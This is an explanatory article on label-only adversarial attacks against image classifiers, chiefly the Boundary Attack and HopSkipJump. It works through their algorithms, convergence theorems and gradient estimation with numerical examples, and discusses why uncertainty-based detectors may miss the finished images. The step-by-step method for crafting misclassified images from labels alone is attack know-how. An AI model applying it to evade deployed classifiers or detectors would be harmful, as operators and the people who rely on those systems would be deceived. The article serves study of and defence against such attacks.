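# HopSkipJump and other label-only attacks on image classifiers, and why uncertainty detectors can miss them

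## Image classifiers, label-only access and detectors

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes. In a label-only attack, the attacker submits altered images and uses only the labels that come back to find a small change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack of this kind, HopSkipJump, that needs far fewer labels than its predecessors. Detectors are programs that try to catch altered images before the classifier's operator acts on their labels.

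### From an image to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the image's dimension, d. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so d is 3,072. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small pictures in ten classes, uses this format. ImageNet, a larger standard collection, has 1,000 classes, and researchers usually scale its photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, so d is 150,528. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

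The network computes one raw score per class from these d numbers. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of each raw score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If the first score rises from 2 to 4, the probabilities become 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. The label is the class with the highest probability.

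A classifier's softmax outputs are not reliable as probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) points out that modest differences in the raw scores produce lopsided outputs because the exponential function grows so fast. In the paper, a handwritten-digit classifier given random noise assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

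Somewhere between a picture that gets the label "cat" and one that gets the label "dog", the label has to change. The decision boundary is the set of images at which the two leading classes tie. Chen and colleagues express this with a margin. If c* is the label of the original image and F_c(x) is the probability of class c for an image x, the margin is

$$S(x) = \max_{c \neq c^*} F_c(x) - F_{c^*}(x)$$

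The margin S is negative while the classifier keeps the original label, positive once another class is more probable, and zero on the boundary. The attacker sees only the label, so they learn only the sign of S. From a single reply, they cannot tell an image with probabilities of 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog" from one with 0.99 for "cat".

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still recognises what it shows. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small to see could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Unlike random noise, the change has to shift the pixel values in a direction that alters the prediction. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a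 network that correctly recognises a tiger cat but labels the same picture a bus after a slight change to the pixel values.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such a small change can have a large effect because an image has many input values. In a unit that computes a weighted sum of d input values, an attacker can move every value by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then rises by ε × m × d, where m is the average size of the weights. With ε and m fixed, the effect grows in proportion to d, so it is 49 times as large for an ImageNet image as for a CIFAR-10 image.

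Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the reasoning to apply. In their best-known demonstration, they changed each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a network that had classified the image as a panda then classified it as a gibbon. Theorists are still working on the problem, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

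An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, and a label-only attacker typically starts from a real picture of the chosen class.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks differ most in how much access to the classifier they require. With access to the whole model (the "white-box" case), an attacker can calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the wrong class's score fastest. With only the probabilities, the attacker can estimate that direction by making small changes and measuring how the probabilities change. With only the labels, the attacker sees no response to most small changes, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the boundary between classes. Researchers also call this label-only setting "decision-based"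 or "hard-label". *GuidedRay* (2026) describes a strict version in which the attacker receives one label per submitted image and has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, scores or training data.

Brendel and colleagues argued that the label-only setting deserves attention because confidence scores are rarely accessible in real applications. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, call it the most realistic threat model and say that an operator can easily weaken attacks that use probabilities by truncating them or adding noise. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) studies a similar setting outside classification, in which models answer questions about images and the attacker sees only the text of the answer.

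However, Suya, Suri and colleagues, who surveyed 164 attacks in *SoK* (2023), think a deployed service is more likely to return scores for its top few classes than a label alone. They cite Google's Cloud Vision and Clarifai, the company whose models Brendel and colleagues attacked. Some classifiers don't accept queries from outsiders at all. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) mentions systems that hospitals use to detect improper access to patient records, which have no reason to offer a public interface.

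So label-only access is probably not typical. The better argument for the label-only setting is that the label is the minimum an online service must return, because an operator cannot withhold it and still provide the service. Anyone who receives probabilities can also read the label off them, so a label-only attack can be used against every service that answers queries. The attacker may not lose much by using only the label. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries each, and an attack that used the top class's confidence score mostly did worse than one that used the label alone.

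### How large a change, and at what cost

Papers on these attacks often measure the size of a change to an image as an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference between any two corresponding values.

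An ℓ∞ distance is easy to read. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, test attacks at a limit of 4/255, which means that no value may move by more than four of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. (At that limit, they found, even advanced attacks without access to the model struggle against classifiers whose training included adversarial examples.)

An ℓ2 distance combines the changes to all d values in an image. Dividing it by √d gives a typical change per value, and multiplying that by 255 converts it to the steps of an image file. Chen and colleagues report that untargeted HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.559 on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries per image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4, so the typical change is 0.559 / 55.4 ≈ 0.0101, or about 2.6 steps out of 255. This is a root-mean-square average, and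 some values will have moved further.

The same ℓ2 distance means a smaller change per value on a larger image. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, a distance of 0.559 changes each value by about 0.37 of a step. Changing about one value in seven by a single step, and leaving the rest unchanged, could produce the same distance. Comparing raw ℓ2 distances between the two datasets is therefore misleading.

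The effort an attack takes is best measured in queries, which an operator can limit, charge for or grow suspicious of. A query is one image submitted and one label received. An iteration is one round of the attack's procedure. In HopSkipJump each round uses a hundred queries or more, so ten iterations can mean well over a thousand submitted images. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the 25,000 queries they allowed per image would take about 14 minutes.

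### Detectors, thresholds and false alarms

A detector computes a score for each incoming image and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so both are needed to judge a detector.

Suppose a detector gives ten clean images the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90, and four adversarial images the scores 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. With the threshold at 0.45, it catches all four adversarial images and flags one clean image, a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the operator cannot accept even one false alarm, the threshold must be above 0.90, where the detector misses all four adversarial images.

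Researchers often summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 36 of the 40 such pairs, so the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.00. Despite its AUROC of 0.90, this detector is useless when the false-alarm rate must be below 10%.

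Real detectors show the same gap. *REALIS* (2026), a test collection for spotting AI-generated images, reports that a detector with an AUROC of 0.81 caught only 12% of the generated images at its fixed threshold, because nearly all images, real and generated, scored below it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined detectors of "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get round a language model's safeguards. For one kind of jailbreak, the detection rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which reference examples the detector had drawn, while the overall AUROC hardly changed.

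The sounder practice is to fix the false-alarm rate first. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses clean images to set its detection threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 2%, then counts the adversarial images caught. Even 2% is high for a busy service, since a million clean images a day would produce 20,000 false alarms.

Detectors of adversarial images draw on four sorts of evidence:

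- The model's uncertainty on a single image, which shows in how widely the probability is spread over the classes (predictive entropy is one measure of this).
- The statistics of a batch, which a test compares with those of known clean images to see whether the two groups differ as a whole.
- The stability of the label around an image, which the detector checks by adding small random changes and seeing whether the label flips.
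- The sequence of queries, in which thousands of nearly identical submissions may give an attack away while it is still under way.

Of these, uncertainty takes the least extra computation to measure, since the classifier already computes the probabilities, and it works fairly well on ordinary mistakes. Hendrycks and Gimpel used only the probability of the predicted class to separate a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors from its correct answers, and got an AUROC of 0.93. The method worked even though the wrong answers had an average probability of 80%, because the correct answers usually had higher probabilities still.

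### Why a finished image ought to look uncertain

Many attacks that use gradients push an image well past the decision boundary. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked assigned its wrong labels an average probability of 97.6%, which leaves little uncertainty for a detector to find. To keep the change small, a label-only attack like HopSkipJump instead moves the image back towards the original and stops just before the label reverts. The output image therefore lies almost exactly on the boundary.

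At a decision boundary, two classes share the highest probability, so neither can exceed one half, which should be easy to detect. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, treat it as well established that adversarial images tend to lie near decision boundaries and show more uncertainty than clean ones. Lee and colleagues describe an existing defence that flags accounts whose queries repeatedly give the top two classes nearly equal probabilities. How could an uncertainty detector miss a finished HopSkipJump image, and why would it matter whether that image has 3,072 values or 150,528?

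## How the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump work, step by step

Both attacks search along the decision boundary for the point closest to the original image, using only the classifier's labels. The idea predates research on adversarial examples and comes from digital watermarking, where the owner of a picture hides a faint pattern in it and a detector program later reports whether the pattern is present.

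### Watermark removal

A watermark detector is a classifier with two classes. An attacker who can run it repeatedly can look for the smallest change to a picture that makes the detector report "no watermark", without knowing how it works. In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer trace the main ingredients of today's label-only attacks, including using binary search to reach the boundary and estimating a gradient there, to work on attacking watermark detectors, which began in 1997. They say HopSkipJump is very similar to one of these older methods, the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack.

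In *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) used that attack on the three pictures in a public contest. The attack adds random noise to a picture and uses binary search to scale the noise until the picture lies on the detector's boundary. Then it changes the noise slightly at one pixel, repeats the binary search, and records whether the boundary is now nearer or further away. Doing this for every pixel gives an estimate of the gradient. The attack then takes a step in the direction that should bring the boundary closer, shortens the step by 30% at a time until the distance falls, and starts again.

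One iteration removed the watermarks with a typical change of 0.3 to 0.4 of a grey level per pixel. But each picture had 262,144 pixels, and a separate binary search for every pixel takes millions of calls to the detector. Comesaña and Pérez-González could make that many calls because they had already guessed the contest's secret key and could run the detector on their own computers.

*Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) showed that removing a watermark and fooling a classifier are the same optimisation problem when the attacker sees only yes-or-no answers. Two groups of researchers had been working on this problem in parallel without noticing. The papers that introduced the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump cite no watermarking work.

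### The Boundary Attack

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2017, starts from an image that is already misclassified but badly distorted, and then reduces the distortion. Nearly all earlier attacks on classifiers start from the original image and modify it until the label changes.

An untargeted attack starts from an image whose pixel values are drawn at random between 0 and 255, and draws a new one if the classifier returns the original label. A targeted attack can start from any image that the classifier assigns to the chosen class.

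Each step after that has two parts, starting with a random sideways move. The attack draws a random change to every pixel value, scales the whole change to a length of δ times the current distance from the original image, and projects the result back onto the sphere around the original, so that the distance stays the same. If the classifier still returns a wrong label, the attack moves a short way straight towards the original, cutting the distance by a fraction ε, and checks the label again. If either check returns the original label, the attack discards the move that failed and tries another random one.

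In a simplified example, each image has two pixel values, which aren't limited to the usual range. The original image is at (0, 0), and the decision boundary is the horizontal line where the second value is 3. The classifier misclassifies everything above the line. The closest point on the boundary to the original image is (0, 3), at a distance of 3.

Suppose the attack has reached a point just above (4, 3), at a distance of 5. With δ = 0.1, a sideways move takes it about 0.5 along the circle of radius 5. In one direction, this leads to (3.68, 3.38), which is still above the line. Moving 5% inwards from there gives (3.50, 3.21), which is also above the line, so the attack keeps it and the distance falls to 4.75. The other direction leads to (4.28, 2.59), which is below the line, so the attack rejects it.

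The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is roughly straight over the length of a sideways move, about half of these moves should stay on the misclassified side. The attack reduces δ when far fewer do, because the boundary bends too much at that scale, and increases δ when half or more do. It adjusts ε in the same way, based on how often the inward moves succeed. Near (0, 3) the circle around the original lies almost entirely below the line, so only the smallest moves can succeed, and both step sizes shrink. Brendel and colleagues regard the attack as finished when ε approaches zero.

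The Boundary Attack is simple and needs little tuning, but it is slow. On an ImageNet classifier, it took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the rejected moves. When the classifier returns the original label at (4.28, 2.59), an attacker could conclude that the opposite direction along the circle is better. The Boundary Attack does not record this. It returns to (4, 3) and draws a new direction with the same probabilities as before.

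The Boundary Attack carries nothing over from one draw to the next except the step sizes. With two pixel values, this loses little information, because there are only two ways to go. An ImageNet image has 150,527 independent sideways directions at any given point, so the loss is greater. Brendel and colleagues suggested improving the attack by choosing new moves based on recent successes and failures.

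### HopSkipJump: the problem and the start

HopSkipJump uses the labels that the Boundary Attack discards. It submits a batch of slightly and randomly changed copies of one boundary point, and uses all their labels, whether original or wrong, to estimate the boundary's orientation there.

Chen and colleagues begin by writing the label as a number. With S as the margin defined earlier, they set

$$\phi(x') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S(x') > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

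For an untargeted attack, φ is 1 whenever the label differs from the original one. For a targeted attack, S is the probability of the chosen class minus the highest probability among the other classes, so φ is 1 only when the classifier returns the chosen label. Either way, one query is enough to find φ. If x* is the original image, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x^*\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(x') = 1$$

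An untargeted attack starts by blending random noise into the original image, raising the share of noise until the classifier changes its label, so the starting image is usually less distorted than pure noise. For targeted attacks, Chen and colleagues drew the starting image at random from the test images of the chosen class.

### One round of the loop

A round begins with a misclassified image x̃, which may lie well inside the wrong class. The attack first looks for the boundary on the straight line between x̃ and the original. Every point on that line is a blend,

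$$\alpha x^* + (1-\alpha)\tilde{x}$$

where α is the weight of the original. At α = 0 the image is misclassified, and at α = 1 it is the original. The attack tries the midpoint, α = 0.5. If that blend is still misclassified, the boundary must lie between 0.5 and 1; if not, it must lie between 0 and 0.5. Each query halves the interval in this way, and when the interval is small enough the attack takes the end that is still misclassified.

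Chen and colleagues set the final width of the interval to $d^{-3/2}$ for ℓ2 distances, where d is the dimension. The search takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image. For ImageNet, the remaining gap to the boundary along the line is at most about 1/58,000,000 of the distance from x̃ to the original.

This gap is much smaller than an image file can record. Rounding the pixel values to whole numbers can move an ImageNet picture many thousands of times further than the gap, and the rounded copy may land on either side of the boundary. Comesaña and Pérez-González may have run into a similar problem when a reviewer copied their finished pictures out of the paper's PDF and the detector found the watermark again in two of the three.

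The search also relies on the classifier giving consistent answers. Chen and colleagues tried HopSkipJump on a classifier that labels an image by a majority vote over randomly altered copies of it. Near the boundary, the vote can change from one query to the next, which made the attack unstable. They solved the problem by stopping the search much earlier, once the interval had narrowed to 0.01.

The resulting boundary point in round t is x_t. The attack now estimates the unit vector v_t along which the margin S rises fastest, which is the direction pointing most directly out of the original class. This takes 100 queries in the first round, and the number grows with √t. Because these queries do not depend on one another's answers, the attacker can submit them all at once, whereas the Boundary Attack has to wait for each label before choosing its next move. The distance to the original image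 does not change during this stage, so, as Maho and colleagues point out, a graph of distance against queries has long flat stretches.

Next the attack moves along v_t, further into the wrong class. The length it tries first is

$$\xi_t = \frac{\|x_t - x^*\|}{\sqrt{t}}$$

The initial step size ξ_t is the full distance from the original image in the first round, half the current distance in the fourth, and a tenth in the hundredth. If the new image has the original label, because the boundary curves or the estimated direction is poor, the attack keeps halving ξ_t until the new image is misclassified. A short enough step will succeed as long as v_t lies within 90 degrees of the true direction and the boundary is smooth.

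Chen and colleagues compared this rule with several others on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and it did best. Step lengths that shrank in proportion to 1/t, or that equalled the full distance in every round, were slightly slower. A search over many possible lengths used more queries at first but eventually caught up. Fixed lengths, which did not depend on the distance, did worse.

The new image is the x̃ of the next round, which begins by returning to the boundary. In full, the loop is:

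```
x̃ ← a misclassified starting image
for t = 1, 2, ..., T:
    x ← the last misclassified point on the way from x̃ to x*   (binary search)
    v ← estimated direction out of the original class          (100·√t queries)
    ξ ← distance from x to x*, divided by √t
    while φ(x + ξv) = −1:
        ξ ← ξ / 2
    x̃ ← x + ξv
output the last misclassified point on the way from x̃ to x*    (binary search)
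```

After each step, the attack also resets any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. Because the loop always ends with a binary search, more rounds bring the finished image closer to the original but don't move it deeper into the wrong class.

### Two rounds with actual numbers

The two-value example shows how the attack gets closer to the original by first moving away from it. The original is again at (0, 0), the boundary is the line at height 3, and the direction out of the original class is straight up, (0, 1). We assume that the attack estimates this direction perfectly.

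Suppose the starting image is (12, 9), at a distance of 15. The binary search first tries α = 0.5, which gives (6, 4.5), still misclassified. Next, α = 0.75 gives (3, 2.25), which has the original label. Then α = 0.625 gives (4.5, 3.375), which is misclassified, and α = 0.6875 gives (3.75, 2.81), which has the original label. The search converges to α = 2/3 and the point (4, 3), at a distance of 5.

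In round 1 the step length is 5/√1 = 5, so the attack moves straight up from (4, 3) to (4, 8). The line from there back to the original is much steeper than the line the attack followed to (4, 3). It crosses the boundary at (1.5, 3), so the distance to the original is now 3.35.

In round 2 the step length is 3.35/√2 = 2.37. The attack moves up to (1.5, 5.37) and returns to the boundary at (0.84, 3), at a distance of 3.11. This is within 4% of the smallest possible distance, 3.

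With a straight boundary and a perfect direction, a longer step is always better. A step of 50 in the first round would have moved the point to (4, 53) and then back to the boundary at (0.23, 3). The step length has to be limited only because real boundaries bend and estimates of the direction are imperfect.

The example also shows how much the attack depends on the estimated direction. If the estimate in round 1 had been (0.8, 0.6), it would have been about 53 degrees off and pointed directly away from the original. The attack would have moved out along the line it came in on, and the binary search would have returned it to (4, 3). An estimate tilted further to the right would have increased the distance. HopSkipJump doesn't check whether the distance has grown, since it halves a step only when the label reverts. The Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack shortens its step until the distance falls.

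### The version for ℓ∞ distance

Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack only for ℓ2 distance. HopSkipJump has an ℓ2 version and a second version that minimises the largest change to any single value. The two versions differ in two places.

The outward step uses only the signs of the estimated direction, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount ξ_t. The rule for ξ_t uses the ℓ∞ distance. Chen and colleagues chose signs because this makes the attack converge faster in practice, as it does in earlier gradient-based attacks.

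The way back to the boundary is different too. Blending with the original would shrink all the changes in proportion, including small ones that do not affect the ℓ∞ distance. The attack instead sets a limit c and cuts back every value that differs from the original by more than c:

$$x_i \leftarrow \min\{\max\{x_i,\; x^*_i - c\},\; x^*_i + c\}$$

Binary search then finds the smallest c at which the image is still misclassified. Starting from (12, 9) in the example, c = 6 gives (6, 6), c = 4 gives (4, 4), and the search ends at (3, 3). No misclassified image has an ℓ∞ distance below 3, so the attack has found the ℓ∞ optimum before its first step. The ℓ2 distance of (3, 3) is 4.24, well above the 3 that the ℓ2 version approaches.

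### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified form of the ℓ2 attack converges. They measure its progress by the cosine of an angle,

$$r_t = \cos\angle\left(x_t - x^*,\; \nabla S(x_t)\right)$$

where ∇S is the gradient of the margin. The first of the two vectors points from the original to the current boundary point, and the second points straight across the boundary. When r_t = 1, the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, and a very small move along the boundary no longer reduces the distance. Such a point is a stationary point. In the example, r_t is 0.6 at (4, 3), 0.89 after one round and 0.96 after two.

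The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The attack knows the true gradient of S at each boundary point.
- The classifier has only two classes.
- S is twice differentiable, its gradient changes at a limited rate in the region around the original where the search takes place, and the gradient stays above some positive size everywhere on the boundary.
- The step length is $\|x_t - x^*\|\,t^{-q}$, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1.

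Under these assumptions there is a constant c such that

$$0 \le 1 - r_t \le c\,t^{\,q-1}$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as t grows, so the attack approaches a stationary point.

The proof tracks the squared distance from the original image. In each round, this distance shrinks by a fraction roughly proportional to $t^{-q}(1 - r_t^2)/r_t$, apart from an error due to the boundary's curvature that is at most proportional to $t^{-2q}$. Because $q$ is above 1/2, the errors have a finite sum. The reductions must also have a finite sum, since the distance can never fall below the distance to the nearest boundary point. But the step fractions $t^{-q}$ sum to infinity when $q$ is below 1, so $r_t$ must come arbitrarily close to 1.

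The exact rate is less well established, because its proof assumes that the terms of a convergent sum must shrink faster than 1/t. That is true if the terms decrease steadily, but not in general. Without this assumption, the proof shows only that the attack repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to a stationary point.

### Why the result need not be the nearest adversarial image

A straight boundary has only one stationary point, the boundary point nearest the original. A boundary that is curved or made up of several pieces can have many. If the example had a third class to the left of the vertical line where the first value is −2, the nearest misclassified image would be just beyond (−2, 0), at a distance of 2. An attack that starts at (12, 9) would still go through (4, 3) and (1.5, 3) towards (0, 3), at a distance of 3. Nothing in the procedure directs it to query the other side of the original,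 and each round would take it closer to (0, 3), where it would stay.

The starting image therefore matters. Chen and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks need more queries partly because HopSkipJump may get stuck at a poor local minimum when it starts from an arbitrary image of the chosen class. Maho and colleagues noticed the same problem in QEBA, a later attack with the same basic loop. Its finished images often kept the label of the random starting image, "stingray" in one case, and were sometimes far from the best solution.

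A local minimum can still be a good result. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different solutions, both about equally far from the original. An attacker can also start again from another image and keep the better result, but this requires a second set of queries.

HopSkipJump does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Its step length corresponds to q = 1/2, just outside the permitted range, and at that value the sum of the error terms has no finite limit. ImageNet classifiers have a thousand classes, and many networks contain units whose response has a sharp corner, so S is not twice differentiable everywhere.

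These departures seem to do little harm in practice. Chen and colleagues even attacked a classifier of handwritten digits that has no useful gradient, because it turns every pixel black or white and passes the result to a collection of decision trees. Against the more vulnerable of two versions, about 96% of the adversarial images were within an ℓ2 distance of 3 of the originals after 1,000 queries.

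The first assumption matters most. The theorem assumes the attack has the true gradient at every boundary point, but the real attack has to estimate the gradient's direction in up to 150,528 dimensions from a few hundred labels, each either 1 or −1.

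## How a direction is estimated from labels alone

At each boundary point, HopSkipJump needs the direction that leads most directly out of the original class. This direction, called the boundary's normal, is at right angles to the boundary. HopSkipJump estimates it from many random changes to the image, each of which alters all the pixel values at once. An attacker could instead change one pixel value at a time, as the watermark attack did. *Prior Convictions* (2018) describes an early attack that did this with a classifier's probabilities, but the number of queries grew in proportion to d and was prohibitive for large images.

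### Averaging the offsets

The attack draws B random offsets. Each offset u_b is a list of d numbers with an ℓ2 length of 1, and every direction is equally likely. The attack scales the offset to a small length δ, adds it to the boundary point x_t and submits the result. If the label is wrong, φ is 1 and the attack keeps the offset as drawn. If the original label comes back, φ is −1 and the attack reverses the offset. With φ_b as the value of φ for the offset u_b, the estimate is the average:

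$$\frac{\phi_1 u_1 + \phi_2 u_2 + \dots + \phi_B u_B}{B}$$

Only the direction of this average matters, so the attack rescales it to length 1.

In the two-value example, the boundary is the line at height 3 and the normal points straight up. Suppose the attack is at the point (4, 3) and draws the offsets (0.8, 0.6), (−0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.96, −0.28). The first two lead above the line, so the attack keeps them. The other two lead below it, so the attack reverses them to (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, 0.28). The average of the four resulting offsets is (0.09, 0.57), which is 9 degrees from straight up.

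The method works because the attack reverses every offset that does not point to the misclassified side, so that all of them do. If the boundary is flat, each offset then has a positive component along the normal, and these components add up. The sideways components are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so they cancel as B grows.

The label-weighted average predates the attack, and Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, trace it to statistical work from 1982. Engineers use it to recover an unknown signal from measurements that record only a plus or minus sign. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies it to offsets drawn in a compressed representation of images.

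The average is informative only if x_t is close to the boundary. If x_t is deep inside the wrong class, every label is 1, so the attack reverses none of the random offsets and their average is unrelated to the boundary.

### Curved boundaries and Theorem 2

On a curved boundary, some offsets get a different label than they would on a flat one, and this can tilt the average. Theorem 2 in the HopSkipJump paper limits the tilt. It assumes that x_t lies exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of the margin S changes at a rate of at most L nearby. If ω is the angle between the true normal and the average over all possible offsets, then

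$$\cos\omega \ge 1 - \frac{9}{8}\left(\frac{L\,\delta\,d}{\|\nabla S(x_t)\|_2}\right)^2$$

As δ goes to zero, the right-hand side goes to 1, so the average offset points exactly along the normal.

Chen and colleagues prove this by dividing the sphere of possible offsets into two caps and a band between them. Offsets in the caps point steeply into or out of the original class, so the boundary's curvature cannot change their labels. It can change the labels only of offsets in the band, which run almost parallel to the boundary. The share of offsets in the band is at most proportional to δ√d, while the average offset's component along the normal shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The error relative to that component is therefore at most proportional to δd, and the loss in the cosine is at most proportional to the square of that, which gives the δ²d² term in the theorem.

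### Concentration of measure

The band matters so much because nearly all random offsets in a high-dimensional space run almost parallel to the boundary. The squares of an offset's d components sum to 1, so a typical component is about 1/√d. The component along the normal is also typically about this size, which is 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for an ImageNet image. About 95% of random offsets are within 2.1 degrees of perpendicular to the normal on CIFAR-10, and within 0.3 degrees on ImageNet. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

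When an image has many pixel values, the estimate is very sensitive to any gap between x_t and the boundary. Suppose x_t is inside the wrong class, and its distance from the boundary is a tenth of the offsets' length. If the image had only two pixel values, 47% of the offsets would reach the original class, but with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, fewer than one in 50 million would. An attack that sent a hundred queries from this point would almost certainly get the same label every time.

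HopSkipJump's two main settings follow from these results. For ℓ2 distances they are

$$\delta_t = \frac{\|\tilde{x}_{t-1} - x^*\|_2}{d}, \qquad \theta = d^{-3/2}$$

where x̃_{t−1} is the misclassified image from which the latest binary search started, and θ is the final width of the search interval. Making δ proportional to 1/d keeps δ²d² from growing with the dimension, so the bound in Theorem 2 gets no worse for larger images. An offset of this length typically moves an image about δ_t/√d along the normal, which is $d^{-3/2}$ times the distance from x̃_{t−1} to the original. The binary search must leave a gap no larger than that, and this is the reason for the very fine tolerance described earlier.

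At the largest gap the tolerance allows, about 84% of the changed copies get a wrong label and 16% get the original one. The useful part of the average is then 61% as large as it would be exactly on the boundary.

Chen and colleagues tested their choice of δ on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose true gradient they could compute. They tried offsets from a hundred times shorter to a hundred times longer than their own, which gave the most accurate directions on average. But the exact length may not matter much to the finished image. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) made the offsets several orders of magnitude longer, widened the search tolerance in proportion, and found that HopSkipJump performed about as well as before. Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition for a small tilt, and real boundaries seem flat enough to tolerate much longer offsets.

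That is useful to an attacker because image files cannot store the default offsets. For an ImageNet picture at an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the original, an offset changes a typical pixel value by about 1/23,000 of the gap between adjacent values in an image file. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) had to deal with rounding when they attacked two commercial face-recognition services. They rounded each copy themselves before submitting it, then averaged the changes that remained.

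### Correcting for an uneven split

When most of the labels are the same, most of the offsets enter the average with the same sign, and their random sideways parts add unnecessary noise. HopSkipJump reduces this noise by subtracting the average label, $\bar\phi$, from each label:

$$\frac{(\phi_1-\bar\phi)\,u_1 + (\phi_2-\bar\phi)\,u_2 + \dots + (\phi_B-\bar\phi)\,u_B}{B-1}$$

If 84 of 100 labels are 1 and 16 are −1, the average label is 0.68. Subtracting this average from each label gives the 84 common offsets a weight of 0.32 each and the 16 rare ones a weight of −1.68 each. The two groups' total weights are then equal in size and opposite in sign, and the expected value of the estimate stays the same.

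According to Theorem 3, this correction reduces the variance of the estimate once the average label is further from zero than roughly 1/√B. With B = 100 queries, that is a split more uneven than about 55 to 45. The printed formula for the saving is wrong for labels of 1 and −1. The correct saving is about the square of the average label, or 46% of the variance for the 84:16 split. With many queries, the printed formula gives about four times that, which is more than the entire variance. The proof uses the average label's deviation from one half, which suits labels of 0 and 1.

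In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the correction made the directions more accurate, especially when δ was badly chosen and the labels were very uneven.

### How accurate the direction is

Theorem 2 is about the average over all possible offsets. With only a hundred, the sideways parts are far from cancelling. The cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true normal shows how much this matters. For a flat boundary and a B much smaller than d, it takes three steps to derive:

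1. The component of a random offset along the normal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is √(2/π) times that, or √(2/(πd)). After the reversals all these components are positive, so B offsets add up to B√(2/(πd)) along the normal.
2. Random offsets in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular to one another. By Pythagoras, the sum of B such offsets, each of length 1, has a length of about √B.
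3. The cosine is the component along the normal divided by the total length:

$$\cos \approx \frac{B\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}}{\sqrt{B}} = \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi d}}$$

In HopSkipJump's first round, where B = 100, the cosine between the estimated direction and the normal to the decision boundary is about 0.14 on CIFAR-10, an angle of 82 degrees, and about 0.02 on ImageNet, an angle of almost 89 degrees.

Li and colleagues also reached a figure of 0.02 for ImageNet. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for a closely related estimator. The formula reduces to the same expression when d is large. They blame such low values for the poor performance of attacks that use the estimator.

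A more accurate estimate takes many queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a version of the formula that also holds when B is large. Under that version, getting within 60 degrees of the normal takes about 1,600 queries per round on CIFAR-10 and 79,000 on ImageNet. A better way of combining the labels would not help much. The number of random samples this average needs grows in proportion to d, which Bruna and Hsu note already matches the theoretical minimum.

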